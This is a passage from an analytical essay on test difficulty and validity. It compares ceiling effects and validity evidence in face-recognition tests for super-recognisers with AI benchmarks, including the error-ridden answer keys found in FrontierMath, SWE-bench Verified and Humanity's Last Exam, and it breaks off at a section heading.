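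These results only partly resemble those of the face test, because the scores bunch for different reasons. The super-recognisers of 2012 averaged 95 out of 102, so they could score only slightly higher. The leaders of the Intelligence Index could score more than 40 points higher, but they still bunch, partly because most of the new tests are short and partly because averaging cancels out real differences. Astra is 11 points ahead of Opus 5.5 on the CritPt subset and four behind on HLE-Diamond, but averaging such differences leaves their index scores at 57 and 58. A single ranking would likewise have hidden the different strengths of the police officers whom Bate et al. tested.

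Competition between developers also closes gaps that a harder test has opened. In OpenAI's September results, five models were within 3.4 points of one another on GPQA Diamond, the older science test, but 43 points apart on Terminal-Bench-Science. On the latter, Astra scored 64.6%, Claude Fable 5.1 52.6%, Claude Opus 5 30.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol 22.4% and Claude Fable 5 21.4%. The harder test therefore separated frontier models by margins far too large to be due to chance. Less than two months later, Artificial Analysis measured 63% for Astra, 59% for Opus 5.5 and 58% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were within five points of Astra, though their predecessors had been more than 30 points behind it, and no model was close to the ceiling.

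## Whether harder items still measure the same ability

A mathematics question becomes harder if it needs a longer proof or if the print is too small to read. Both changes mean fewer people get it right, but only the longer proof demands more mathematics. Validity is the extent to which a test measures what its users think it measures. A test can be reliable without being valid, because it can consistently measure the wrong thing.

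### Why a wider spread proves little

Test makers often credit harder items with spreading out people whose scores used to bunch together. *The Oxford Face Matching Test*, for example, reports that harder items increased the variance of scores on a test of judging whether two pictures show the same person, and lists this among the results that support the test's validity. The wider spread doesn't bear on validity, unlike the other results on the list, such as a correlation with the Cambridge test.

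Suppose a tester adds 30 questions on Hungarian vocabulary to the original form of the face test. Super-recognisers who all scored 72 would get different totals. The ranking would also be reliable, because whoever knew the most Hungarian this week would still know the most next week. But it would not rank them by their memory for faces.

Among ordinary test-takers, comparing the new items with the old ones can expose a mistake as crude as this. The comparison doesn't work for the high scorers the new items are meant for, because their scores on the old items vary too little to correlate usefully with their scores on the new ones. Evidence about them has to come from another test hard enough to separate them, or from what they can do in practice.

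### Noise and the fourth section

Bobak and colleagues suspect that the fourth section of the extended form partly measures a different ability. Its heavy noise may hide the arrangement of the features so thoroughly that test-takers struggle to make out a face at all (face detection), rather than to tell whose face it is. Walker, Palermo and Gignac (2025), in *The inter-association between face processing, intelligence, and autistic-like nonverbal communication*, treat detection, perception, memory and the reading of expressions as distinct but related abilities. In earlier studies they review, tests of detection, perception and memory correlated at only 0.10 to 0.48. A section that mainly measured detection would therefore measure memory poorly.

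The test can't measure face detection alone, however, because all three pictures in every item contain a face. A person who detects all three still has to recognize which picture shows one of the six men studied earlier. At most, people must detect the faces before they can use their memory to choose among them.

Bobak and colleagues' main evidence is that women's lead on the second and third sections disappears on the fourth, perhaps because men and women are equally good at detection. The floor effect could also hide a real difference, but the published figures allow a rough check. If the fourth section measured the same ability as the second and third, but less reliably, women should have led by about 1.4 points. The men's scores were more spread out, and the few strongest people earn most of the marks on very hard items, so allowing for this lowers the expected lead to about 0.9 points.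 Men led by 0.3 points, about two standard errors from the expected result. The floor effect probably explains only part of the missing lead.

The standard deviations of the four sections provide a second check on how strongly the fourth section correlates with the second and third. The variance of a total is the sum of the sections' variances plus twice the covariance of each pair, where the covariance is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. The British group's total had a variance of 12.32², or 151.8. The four sections' variances add up to 65.7, so the other 86.1 comes from the covariances. If the second and third sections correlated at 0.74, as they did in 2006, that pair contributes 34.9. Scores on the first section hardly vary, so the pairs that include it can contribute perhaps 4 to 9. The remaining 42 to 47 implies that the fourth section correlated with the second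 and third at about 0.52 to 0.57.

Part of the shortfall is due to luck, which weakens any correlation. Correcting for luck with the reliability estimates given earlier for each section puts the correlation between the underlying abilities at roughly 0.75 to 0.8, compared with about 0.9 between the second and third sections. For ordinary people, the fourth section seems to measure mostly the same ability and partly something else, though a floor effect may also lower its correlations.

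Some individual items look like worse measures of the ability than the section as a whole. *EGEFACE* (Amado, Karataş and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that certain items of the extended form correlate negatively with the total score, so people with higher totals are less likely to get them right. It also cites a study of the third section in which noise lowered ordinary people's scores more than those of people with prosopagnosia. This is weaker evidence against noise than it seems, because scores already close to chance have less room to fall.

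### High scorers on other tests

If the extended form measures a general ability to recognise faces, people who do very well on it should also do well on quite different face tests. Davis, Bretfelean and colleagues (2020), in *Super-recognisers*, tested this with long delays. In their first experiment, 597 people watched ten one-minute videos, each of a different person. Between one day and several months later, they tried to pick each person out of a line-up of six. The second experiment had 1,421 participants and 20 shorter videos, and half of its line-ups did not include the person from the video.

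Davis and colleagues classed anyone who scored at least 95 on the extended form as a super-recogniser and compared them with controls who had scored between 58 and 83. In the second experiment, super-recognisers picked out 51% of the people who were present and controls 38%, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. About three-quarters of the super-recognisers beat the average control in each experiment, but only 26% in the first and 28% in the second did so by a statistically significant margin.

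The low share of significant results reflects the limits of the line-up test more than the ability of the super-recognisers. The person was present in only ten line-ups, so a super-recogniser typically needed about eight right to score significantly above the controls. Someone who would recognise 70% of such people in the long run, almost twice the controls' rate, would reach eight only 38% of the time. Davis and colleagues make the same point about the shortness of their test. Also, only 38% of participants finished the first experiment, and ordinary scorers were more likely to drop out, so the remaining controls may have been unusually good or keen.

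Many super-recognisers did worse than the average control, eight of them significantly so in the second experiment. Amado and colleagues interpret the results as showing that delays reveal weaknesses that an immediate test misses. But the super-recognisers' lead was about the same at every delay, even when there was almost no delay, so forgetting doesn't seem to explain the modest overlap. The more likely reasons are the short test and the change of task, from cropped grey photographs to videos of people walking.

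Bate, Frowd and colleagues (2018), in *Applied screening tests for the detection of superior face recognition*, gave four tests to 200 volunteers who believed they were super-recognisers. Besides the extended form, they used three new tests:

- The Models Memory Test has a similar layout to the Cambridge test but uses colour photographs of male models taken on different days, with changes of hair, beard and setting. In half of its 90 items none of the three faces is one the test-taker has learned.
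- The Pairs Matching Test asks whether two photographs, both in view, show the same person.
- The Crowds test asks whether a police-style composite picture matches anyone in a photograph of a crowd.

Cut-offs were based on the scores of 40 controls, which gave a threshold of 90 on the extended form rather than the usual 95. Of the 89 volunteers who reached it, 49 (55%) also passed the Models Memory Test, compared with 36 (32%) of the 111 who fell short. Volunteers who passed the extended form were thus considerably more likely to pass the Models Memory Test, but many still failed it.

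Thirty-seven volunteers passed three tests and another 82 passed two, so 59.5% of the 200 showed some consistency. Amado and colleagues misreport this figure as the share of super-recognisers identified by the extended form who kept outperforming controls. The nearest equivalent is 42%, since 37 of the 89 passed both memory tests and the matching test. Only one volunteer passed the Crowds test, and scores on it were only weakly related to scores on the memory tests. Bate and colleagues suggest that searching a crowd may depend more on attention, and that composites are poor likenesses.

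### Matching faces and rejecting strangers

Two tests can disagree because one of them is flawed or because they measure different skills. Police work needs at least two skills that the extended form doesn't test directly: matching faces and noticing when the person sought isn't there (rejection).

Scores on the extended form and the matching test correlated at 0.48 among Bate and colleagues' volunteers. Eighteen people excelled at matching but passed neither memory test. Only three of them had an unusually large gap between their extended-form and matching scores compared with controls. These three scored about 70% on the extended form, close to the controls' average, and about 90% on matching. Nobody had a significant gap in the other direction. This is thin evidence for a separate kind of "super matcher", and the researchers didn't give the three a second matching test. In their 2021 review,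 Bate and colleagues leave open whether such gaps reflect real types of super-recogniser or weaknesses in the tests.

The evidence for a split between recognition and rejection is stronger. When Bate and colleagues averaged each volunteer's results across tests, success at recognising faces that were present was almost uncorrelated (0.07) with success at rejecting strangers. The controls' cut-off for recognition was beaten by 103 volunteers, the cut-off for rejection by nine, and both by only five. True super-recognisers are probably less rare than this suggests, because the controls' rejection scores varied so much that passing on rejection required 96% correct. Davis and colleagues' super-recognisers rejected 43% of the line-ups that didn't include the right person, compared with 33% for controls. So a high score on the extended form is associated with better rejection on average, but less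 closely than with better recognition.

### Two other ways to make a face test harder

Dunn, Summersby and colleagues designed the UNSW Face Test to find super-recognisers online (*UNSW Face Test*, 2020). Its difficulty comes from the differences between ordinary photographs of the same person, with no added noise. Test-takers first study 20 studio portraits for five seconds each, then look at social media pictures of 40 people and say which people they have seen before. In the second part, they memorise one portrait at a time and sort four pictures by whether they show that person.

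The comparison group averaged 58.9% (guessing gives 50%), with a standard deviation of 5.8 points. A perfect score is therefore about seven standard deviations above the average, compared with 2.5 on the extended form. The best score among the roughly 24,000 people tested was 93.3%.

Dunn and colleagues also looked for outside evidence, since so much headroom would prove nothing by itself. They took 836 people who had completed the UNSW test, the extended form and a matching test, and selected the top scorers on one test using increasingly strict cut-offs. As the cut-off on the UNSW test became stricter, the selected people did better on the other two tests, but stricter cut-offs on the extended form brought no such improvement. The extended form therefore failed what is close to a direct test of whether the top of a scale measures something general.

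The comparison was somewhat unequal because the extended form's lower ceiling left little room for a stricter cut-off. The matching test had its own ceiling, which could hide improvement among the best performers. Dunn and colleagues also had an interest in their own test doing well.

In the same study, the UNSW test correlated at 0.54 with the original form in one laboratory group and at 0.31 with the extended form in another. If the 30 extra items measured face memory as well as the first 72, the correlation should have stayed about the same or risen. But the difference is just short of statistical significance, and the groups may have differed in other ways.

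The UNSW test has weaknesses too. When people took it twice, a week apart, their scores correlated at 0.59, compared with 0.70 for the original form in earlier work. With a correlation of 0.59, someone who scores three standard deviations above average the first time would be expected to score about 1.8 above average the second time. Half of the test's faces are of people of Asian or Indian descent, so scores may partly depend on which faces a person grew up among.

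Amado and colleagues used a face recognition algorithm to set the difficulty of EGEFACE, a test from Ege University in Turkey. The algorithm measured how alike the faces were, and the most similar ones went in the last of three blocks. Half of the items involve moving faces, and half show people the test-taker hasn't studied. Performance fell from 0.87 in the first block to 0.73 in the second and 0.61 in the third, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

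The algorithm can explain only part of the decline that the researchers attribute to it. Faces in the first and second blocks were almost equally alike, with average distances of 0.69 and 0.68, yet performance dropped most between those two blocks. The second block has 16 faces to learn instead of eight, so much of the added difficulty comes from having more to remember. That is a reasonable demand in a memory test, but it is different from telling similar faces apart.

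EGEFACE provides a check that the fourth section lacks. In a group of 589 people, each of its three blocks correlated with the extended form at 0.34 to 0.39. The hardest block correlated with this outside test about as strongly as the easiest, as expected if items become harder without changing what they measure. But only 11 people scored more than two standard deviations above the average, so the study provides little evidence about super-recognisers.

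Amado and colleagues also criticise how Russell made his items hard. They argue that smiling faces and repeated distractors look familiar, which makes people readier to say they have seen a face before. That would be a serious flaw in a test that asks for a yes or no to each face, but in the Cambridge test people must always choose one of three faces, so a general readiness to say yes doesn't help them. Amado and colleagues' objection that people rarely see faces covered in visual noise is harder to answer.

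### The case for the extended form

Correlations with other tests strongly support the original form as a test of faces in particular. *Individual Differences in Holistic Processing Predict the Own-Race Advantage in Recognition Memory* collects correlations of 0.51 and 0.70 with naming famous faces and 0.60 with face perception, but only 0.26 with memory for other pictures and 0.17 with memory for words.

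Scores on the extended form also correlate with scores on other face tests. In Bobak and colleagues' unselected group, the correlation with accuracy on the perception test was 0.55. But the fourth section contributes less than a third of the items, so the total score could correlate this strongly even if the new items added little.

The best evidence that the harder items still measure the same ability comes from Bate and colleagues' volunteers, many of whom scored near the top. Their scores on the extended form correlated at 0.65 with the number of men they recognised in the Models Memory Test, which uses natural photographs without noise. (The study also reports a correlation of only 0.15 with total scores on that test, which is hard to reconcile with its other figures.) The noisy items may demand other skills as well, but people who do well on the extended form also tend to recognise faces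 in clear photographs.

Bate and colleagues' 2021 review counted 25 studies of super-recognisers, 20 of which used the extended form to select them, and *The role of expansion and adaptability of face-space for individual differences* calls that form well established. A shared test makes results easier to compare. But if nearly everyone whom researchers study as a super-recogniser has passed this test, their studies can't reveal the people it misses. In Bate and colleagues' sample, those were the 36 who passed only the other memory test.

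### What makes an AI item hard

A benchmark author has more ways to raise difficulty than a face tester, and some of them still measure the same ability. The simplest is to add answer options. With a slope of 1, an item's maximum information rises from 0.155 with four options to 0.206 with ten, a gain of one-third. The item still tests the same knowledge, as long as the extra options are plainly wrong to anyone with that knowledge. If they are nearly right, the item begins to test how well a model guesses what the author had in mind.

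A model that reasons perfectly can still get a question wrong because it doesn't know an obscure fact. Whether that is a fault depends on the purpose of the test. For instance, Claude Opus 5.5's lead over GPT-6 Astra on HLE-Diamond came only from the knowledge questions. The overall score would mislead a reader who took it as a measure of reasoning, but not one who wanted a well-informed assistant.

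Longer tasks magnify small differences in reliability. Suppose a task has 50 steps, all of which must succeed, and a model can't repair its mistakes. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 61% of such tasks (0.99 to the power of 50), and one that gets each step right 99.5% of the time finishes 78%. In practice, models can notice and undo errors, and they have to keep track of what they have done, so a long task measures those abilities as well as skill at single steps.

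When a model uses tools, its score reflects both the model and its software, as Astra's very different results in the two ARC-AGI-3 set-ups showed. Unclear wording is the least useful source of difficulty, since a model can fail by reading a question in a sensible way that its writer didn't intend.

Unlike psychologists testing people, AI testers can repeat a question without the model remembering earlier attempts. They can therefore give a model the same question with four options and with ten, with and without tools, or in the original and a clearer wording, and measure the effect of each change. If clearer wording alone reverses the order of two models, their original ranking depended partly on how they interpreted the wording.

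### Correlations among AI benchmarks

Other benchmarks can also provide outside evidence for a benchmark. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, treated 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 as test-takers and 14 benchmarks as tests. The "G" in the title is an analogue of general intelligence, the common factor that psychologists find when people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

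Krakauer measured it by principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test scores that accounts for the most variation between test-takers. This combination, called the first component, typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in human intelligence testing. Among the 19 models with scores on each of five major benchmarks, it accounted for 90%. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and science.

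The 90% figure overstates how much harder and easier benchmarks measure the same thing. Newer models are better at nearly everything, which makes any two benchmarks correlate even if they have little else in common. After Krakauer removed the average improvement over time, the first component still accounted for 77%, so a substantial common factor remains. An earlier study of 591 models, which Krakauer cites, put the first component's share at about 66%.

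Krakauer then looked at separate periods, using four of the five benchmarks.

| Release period | Models | Average correlation between benchmarks | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer reads the decline as a sign that models are specialising, especially since the arrival of models that reason at length. The last row is weak evidence because it contains only four models, as Krakauer acknowledges. With so few models, even four unrelated benchmarks would produce a first component that explains around 60% of the variance on average. The ceiling effect could also explain the decline. As models approach the top of the older benchmarks, their scores differ less and chance accounts for more of the remaining differences, so correlations fall even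 if the abilities remain as closely linked as before.

The study's evidence for a second dimension of ability is also mixed. It measures the effective number of dimensions by

d = (sum of the eigenvalues)²/(sum of the squared eigenvalues)

where each eigenvalue is the amount of variation that one component accounts for. If a single component accounts for everything, d is 1. Krakauer reports in one place that d rose to 1.9 on the five benchmarks as reasoning models arrived, and in another that it is 1.23 for all 19 models. The published eigenvalues (4.50, 0.35, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03) give 1.24, which supports the lower figure.

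After Krakauer subtracted the common component, the ten remaining correlations averaged −0.24, and seven were negative. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the common component, so each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero. This alone would produce an average correlation of about −0.25, so the negative correlations are little evidence that models trade one skill for another.

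Among the remainders, competition mathematics correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school mathematics correlated with programming (0.53). The harder mathematics benchmark had more in common with hard science questions than with easier mathematics. Krakauer interprets the two groups as reasoning and execution, but they could equally be hard tests and easy tests. Weak models differ from one another mainly on easy tests, because they fail nearly everything on the hard ones, and strong models differ mainly on hard tests. That alone can make tests of similar difficulty correlate, whatever their subject.

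MMLU and its harder version, MMLU-Pro, provide weak evidence that making a test harder changes what it measures. Scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, correlated at roughly 0.9 with scores on the original MMLU, judging by the weights of HumanEval and MMLU in the analysis. The correlation with MMLU-Pro was 0.04, and Krakauer concludes that programming and hard general knowledge are nearly independent. But the study accepts correlations from as few as five models, and with five, a result of 0.04 is compatible with any true value from about −0.87 to 0.89. MMLU-Pro is also recent enough that the models with scores on it were mostly strong programmers already, which could have lowered the correlation.

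All these correlations describe models across a wide range of ability. They provide much less evidence about whether a hard benchmark ranks the few best models by the same ability. Dunn and colleagues answered that question for faces by using stricter cut-offs. For AI models, scattered results near the top, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro's on the two Terminal-Bench tests, give some reason for doubt.

### From test scores to practical work

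The most useful outside evidence would be how well test-takers do the work people want them for. For faces, Davis and colleagues report that seven super-recognisers in London's Metropolitan Police identified suspects 1,071 times in 30 months. But this doesn't show that test scores predict such results. That would require comparing these officers with lower-scoring colleagues who did the same job.

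Claude Opus 4.6 passed most of Anthropic's automated research tests, but most of the employees surveyed doubted that it could do an entry-level researcher's job. This suggests that the job required things the tests left out, so a score alone may be a poor guide to practical ability. However, the employees gave opinions rather than measurements, and they judged the level of one model, not how several models rank.

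To check a benchmark's ranking, researchers would give several models the same real assignments and have people judge the results without knowing which model produced them. This is difficult because there are few frontier models. Five models can finish in 120 orders, so agreement between the benchmark and the assignments would be significant at the usual 5% level only if the two orders were identical or differed by a single swap of neighbours. Adding older models would make agreement easier to detect, but mostly because newer models do better on both the benchmark and the assignments.

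## Wrong answer keys among the hardest items

Adding noise to a photo in the face test makes the man harder to recognise but doesn't change who he is. The answer key would still be right even if the noise hid his face completely, because the test makers started with the clear photo.

The answer to a research-level question comes from its author's own reasoning, and harder questions usually take more reasoning. If a solution has 20 steps and the author gets each one right 99% of the time, the final answer is right only 82% of the time. Checking the solution may take as long as writing it did.

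A key can fail in three ways. The stored answer may be wrong, the question's wording may support a different answer from the one its author intended, or the marking program may reject a correct response. In each case, a test-taker who answers correctly gets no credit.

### The FrontierMath audit

Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem in Epoch AI's FrontierMath for correctness and ambiguity, but second reviews of a random sample still found errors in about one problem in 20 (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, *FrontierMath*, 2024). By October 2025, Epoch was giving its original estimate of the error rate as 7%. It knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems but assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025).

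Meanwhile, individual errors kept turning up. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that the first sample problem Epoch published contained a meaningless formula, which the problem's author confirmed. In January 2026 Epoch AI reported faults in two Tier 4 problems. The marking program for one had rejected correct answers from GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and three settings of GPT-5.2, and the statement of the other problem was wrong. Epoch also corrected a public problem whose answer key was wrong for the question as written; several models had found the right answer.

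Epoch then ran an AI-assisted review of the whole set. In a notice dated 11 May 2026 in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, it reported that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of these flags were valid, but had people review the set before it changed any scores. It released the corrected version on 12 June.

| | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
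|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

The error rate was thus six times Epoch's original estimate. Mantell and Stewart call the errors "small but critical". A second-hand account by abvx, *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, mentions lost signs, off-by-one answers and correct solutions translated into faulty checking code. It adds that GPT-5.5 reportedly found many of the errors.

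Mathematicians may have missed so many errors because they read the author's solution instead of solving the problem themselves. A reader following someone else's argument can easily miss a sign error. Reviewers can run an AI model on the problem as many times as they like without showing it the solution, then investigate any answer that differs from the key.

Tier 4 had no higher error rate than the easier tiers, which suggests that harder problems don't necessarily have worse keys. But its errors were harder to repair. Epoch removed 7 of its 19 faulty problems, compared with 5 of 128 in the other tiers. An AI reviewer is also less likely to notice a wrong key if it can't solve the problem, so the audit could have missed more errors in Tier 4. A later result suggests that few remain. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which cites Epoch's data, lists GPT-6.1 Sol at 100% on the corrected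 private problems, a score it would be very unlikely to reach if any of their keys were still wrong.

### Scores before and after the corrections

The table shows three OpenAI models. The earlier scores come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. For the corrected problems, The Aggregate Digest (2026) gives GPT-5.4 Pro's scores, and Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) gives the other models' scores from the LM Council leaderboard.

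| Model | Tier 4 before | Tier 4 after | Tiers 1–3 before | Tiers 1–3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 39.6% | 78.0% | 52.4% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 35.4% | 72.5% | 51.7% | – |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38.0% | 58.5% | 50.0% | 82.5% |

GPT-5.5's Tier 4 score therefore roughly doubled. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives a slightly higher corrected score of about 75%.

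Wrong answer keys can't fully explain why GPT-5.5 Pro scored higher on Tier 4 after the audit, although Digital Applied concludes that the old version had been marking correct answers as wrong. The model solved 19 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems before the audit and 32 of the remaining 41 after it, which is 13 more, but Epoch corrected only 12. Even if the model solved every corrected problem, it must also have solved at least one unchanged problem that it had failed before. Luck or different test settings probably account for part of the rise. In Tiers 1–3, the corrections could explain the whole rise, since GPT-5.5 Pro solved 98 more problems and Epoch had corrected 123.

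Mantell and Stewart report that all scores rose while the ranking of models stayed similar. GPT-5.5 moved from one problem behind GPT-5.4 Pro on Tier 4 to 14 points ahead, a gap of only 1.3 standard errors. GPT-5.5 Pro's lead over GPT-5.4 Pro grew from one problem to eight, or 1.9 standard errors. The corrected test therefore separated the two Pro models better than the old one did, without any harder items.

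A simple model shows why. Suppose a share w of the items have wrong keys and no test-taker ever matches one. Then

observed score = (1 − w) × score on the sound items

Gaps between scores shrink by the same factor. With w = 0.42, two models that solve 90% and 80% of the sound items score 52% and 46%. The faulty items neither change the order of the models nor provide any information about it. Repairing all of them would give the test 72% more working items.

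Old scores can still distort rankings when they are listed beside corrected ones. LLM Reference ranks GPT-5.5 Pro 11th based on its uncorrected score of 39.6%, but the corrected score of 78.0% would tie it for seventh.

### A false ceiling

Wrong answer keys limit the score of even a perfect test-taker. Before the audit, the private part of Tiers 1–3 had 290 problems, of which between 162 and 172 were sound, depending on how many of the faulty problems were in the small public set instead. If every error made its problem unsolvable, the highest possible score was between 56% and 59%.

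In October 2025, before anyone knew this, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI tried to estimate how much of FrontierMath the models of the time could solve at all. GPT-5 attempted every problem 32 times. It solved 29% in a single run and 46% at least once across the 32 runs, but each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before. Burnham then gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had ever solved, and it solved none of them. Across all runs, including those by other models, 165 problems (57%) were solved at least once.

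Burnham guessed that even unlimited attempts would not take these models past 70%. After allowing for errors in 10% of the problems, that left about 20% that the models could not solve. The audit suggests instead that much of the unsolved 43% was due to faulty keys. Repeated attempts help with a problem that a model solves rarely, but not with one whose correct answer the marking program rejects. The share of problems ever solved closely matches the share without errors partly by luck, since the models had probably matched some faulty keys and failed some sound problems.

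By April 2026, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored between 47.6% and 52.4% on Tiers 1–3. The models were probably close to a ceiling created by errors in the answer keys, although their scores looked like stagnation. Adding harder problems with equally unreliable keys would have created a second false ceiling.

### Why selecting failed items collects errors

A common way to make a benchmark harder is to try candidate items on a strong model and keep those it fails. Almost every item with a wrong key survives this filter, because a correct answer doesn't match the key.

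Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate items (5%) have wrong keys. The model solves 90% of the 950 sound items and never matches a wrong key. It then fails 95 sound items and all 50 faulty ones, so 50 of the 145 items it fails, or 34%, have wrong keys. In general, if w is the share of wrong keys among the candidates and f is the share of sound items that the model fails, the share of wrong keys among its failures is

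w/(w + (1 − w)f)

| Sound items that the model solves | Sound items that it fails | Items with wrong keys | Share of failed items with wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 855 | 50 | 6% |
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 99% | about 10 | 50 | 84% |

The filter does little harm while models are weak, but the harm grows steadily as they improve, even if item writers are as careful as ever. Requiring several strong models to fail an item has a similar effect, because fewer sound items survive.

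A new test made from the problems GPT-5 failed in the old FrontierMath would have consisted mostly of faulty problems. In 32 runs, GPT-5 never solved 156 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3. If it never matched a faulty key, between 76% and 82% of the 156 contained errors. Even if only a third of all 290 problems were unsolvable, in line with the flags of May 2026, they would make up about 62% of the 156.

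The programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified provides a second case. OpenAI helped build it in 2024, when software developers screened out problems with vague descriptions or unfair tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently. At least 59% had either tests that rejected working solutions or descriptions that left out something the tests required. For example, some tests required a function name that the description never gave.

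That rate applies only to problems a strong model struggled with. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of all 500. If correct solutions to these problems always failed the tests, a perfect programmer could score no more than about 84%. The leading models' scores of around 80% were therefore much closer to the real ceiling than they seemed.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. It also found that leading models could reproduce some of the original solutions from memory. A model that remembers the expected code can pass a test that rejects other correct code, so wrong answer keys can reward memorisation as well as lower scores.

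Humanity's Last Exam sent a question to human reviewers only if several leading models of late 2024 had failed it. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 got past the models. If just 3% of all attempts had wrong answer keys that no model matched, they would make up about 16% of the questions that got through. This estimate is rough because many attempts were new versions of the same question.

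In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse checked the exam's chemistry and biology questions with an AI agent that searches scientific papers, and had experts review a sample. It estimated that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the questions. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, but laboratories have made only a few atoms of this artificial element, and it may not even be a gas. The exam's makers commissioned their own expert review, which put the share of problematic questions in these subjects at about 18%. The difference between the two estimates suggests that such questions are hard to mark. The makers announced that they would keep revising the exam.

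### The filter model's own weaknesses

A test made from one model's failures is also unfair to that model, because it starts at zero while an equally able model with different weaknesses starts above zero. Of the 156 problems that GPT-5 never solved, other models had solved 31. ChatGPT Agent, the only model that could search the web, had solved 14 problems that no other model had. A test built from GPT-5's failures would therefore have favoured models with web search, whatever their mathematical ability.

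A model can also fail an item by bad luck. GPT-5 typically failed about 205 problems in a single run, but it solved roughly 49 of them in at least one of its other runs. If a benchmark maker keeps the items a model failed on one attempt, that model's score on them will rise when it tries again, even if the model hasn't improved.

These biases were probably moderate in FrontierMath. Of the 165 problems ever solved, 140 were solved by at least two of the six groups of runs that Burnham compared, so the models mostly succeeded on the same ones. A benchmark maker can reduce the bias further by filtering with models from several developers and leaving those models out of the first ranking.

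Because wrong keys are concentrated among the items that models fail, those failures are also a good guide to which items need checking. In the worked example, someone who checks only the 145 failed items will find all 50 wrong keys and can ignore the other 855. It is a mistake to put failed items into a test without checking them first.

### Better keys, or no key at all

The most direct safeguard is for the makers to have someone who hasn't seen the author's answer solve each problem, then investigate any disagreement. Suppose the author is wrong on 5% of problems and the solver on 20%, their errors are independent, and they never give the same wrong answer. They will disagree on 24% of the problems, and every answer they agree on will be right.

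The assumption that wrong answers don't coincide is reasonable for FrontierMath. Its answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, and Besiroglu and colleagues put the chance of a correct guess below 1%. If several models give the same answer and it differs from the key, the key is suspect. The models may still share a mistake or misread the question in the same way, so people have to decide whether the key is wrong. This method is also weakest for problems that only the author can solve, which are the ones a benchmark maker would most like to add.

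Another option is to have experts mark complete proofs instead of comparing a final answer with a key. First Proof, a test of AI systems on research mathematics, did this. Its graders met at Harvard for two days to review the proofs, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. They accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and easy to repair, as mathematics journals often do, but some proofs were borderline. A chart from Harvard FAS shows each reviewer's grade and marks the answers that needed minor revisions for mathematical errors or inadequate citations. Expert marking can give credit to a correct proof that the problem's author never thought of. But it is slow, and a difference of one problem between two models may depend on which flaws the graders accept as minor.

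Computer-checked proofs remove most of that judgement. In Epoch's set of 68 unsolved Erdős problems, a model has to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Epoch needs no stored answer, and the checking program is designed to resist attempts to cheat. However, the Lean statement of a problem can still be wrong. Google's Formal Conjectures project had already written statements for 50 of the problems, and Epoch used AI to write the other 18. Those 18 passed Epoch's initial review, but Epoch acknowledges that it lacks Lean experts and is looking for outside reviewers. An error in a statement could make a problem impossible to solve, as a wrong answer key can, or far too easy, because a model might disprove the faulty statement instead of resolving Erdős's problem.

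Lean also makes the task longer. When an OpenAI model resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, the written proof took 18 pages, while a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines. Most of the extra length came from a deep theorem that the paper could cite but that Lean's library didn't yet contain. A model could find a correct proof and still fail because it ran out of budget while translating it into Lean. That would bring back a false ceiling that has little to do with mathematical discovery.

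Some tasks avoid both problems because their answers are hard to find but easy to check. Factoring a large enough number is extremely difficult, but anyone with a computer can multiply two proposed factors together. A counterexample to a conjecture can also be easy to verify. But the check has to test the property that matters. The programs that mark SWE-bench Verified are quick and automatic, but some of them tested for one particular solution instead of for working software. Many important abilities have no such check, so a benchmark limited to these tasks would leave them out.

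Epoch AI's *AI in math* summarizes Burnham's argument that makers of new reasoning benchmarks must give up at least one of four things: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading and human experts' superiority over AI. A benchmark of unsolved problems with easily checked answers keeps the easy grading but gives up the experts' superiority. The makers don't need to know the solutions in advance, but nobody knows how hard the problems are or whether any current model has a chance of solving them.

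## Keeping scores comparable while models improve

Russell's 30 items are still hard because memory for faces changes little from one group of young adults to the next. On the first 72 items, the British group of 2016 had almost the same average score as Duchaine and Nakayama's participants ten years earlier. Few people have reason to practise for the test, and researchers who need to retest someone can use a version with different faces. *Tests of Unfamiliar Facial Identity Memory* lists Australian and Chinese versions, and two with computer-generated faces.

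AI developers release stronger models within months. Krakauer points out that developers design each model to improve on its predecessors and optimise it against benchmarks they already know, so the models aren't a sample from a natural population. Tests of people have no such feedback loop. A rising benchmark score can therefore mean that models have become more capable, that developers have prepared them for that test, or both.

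### What the original 72 items preserve

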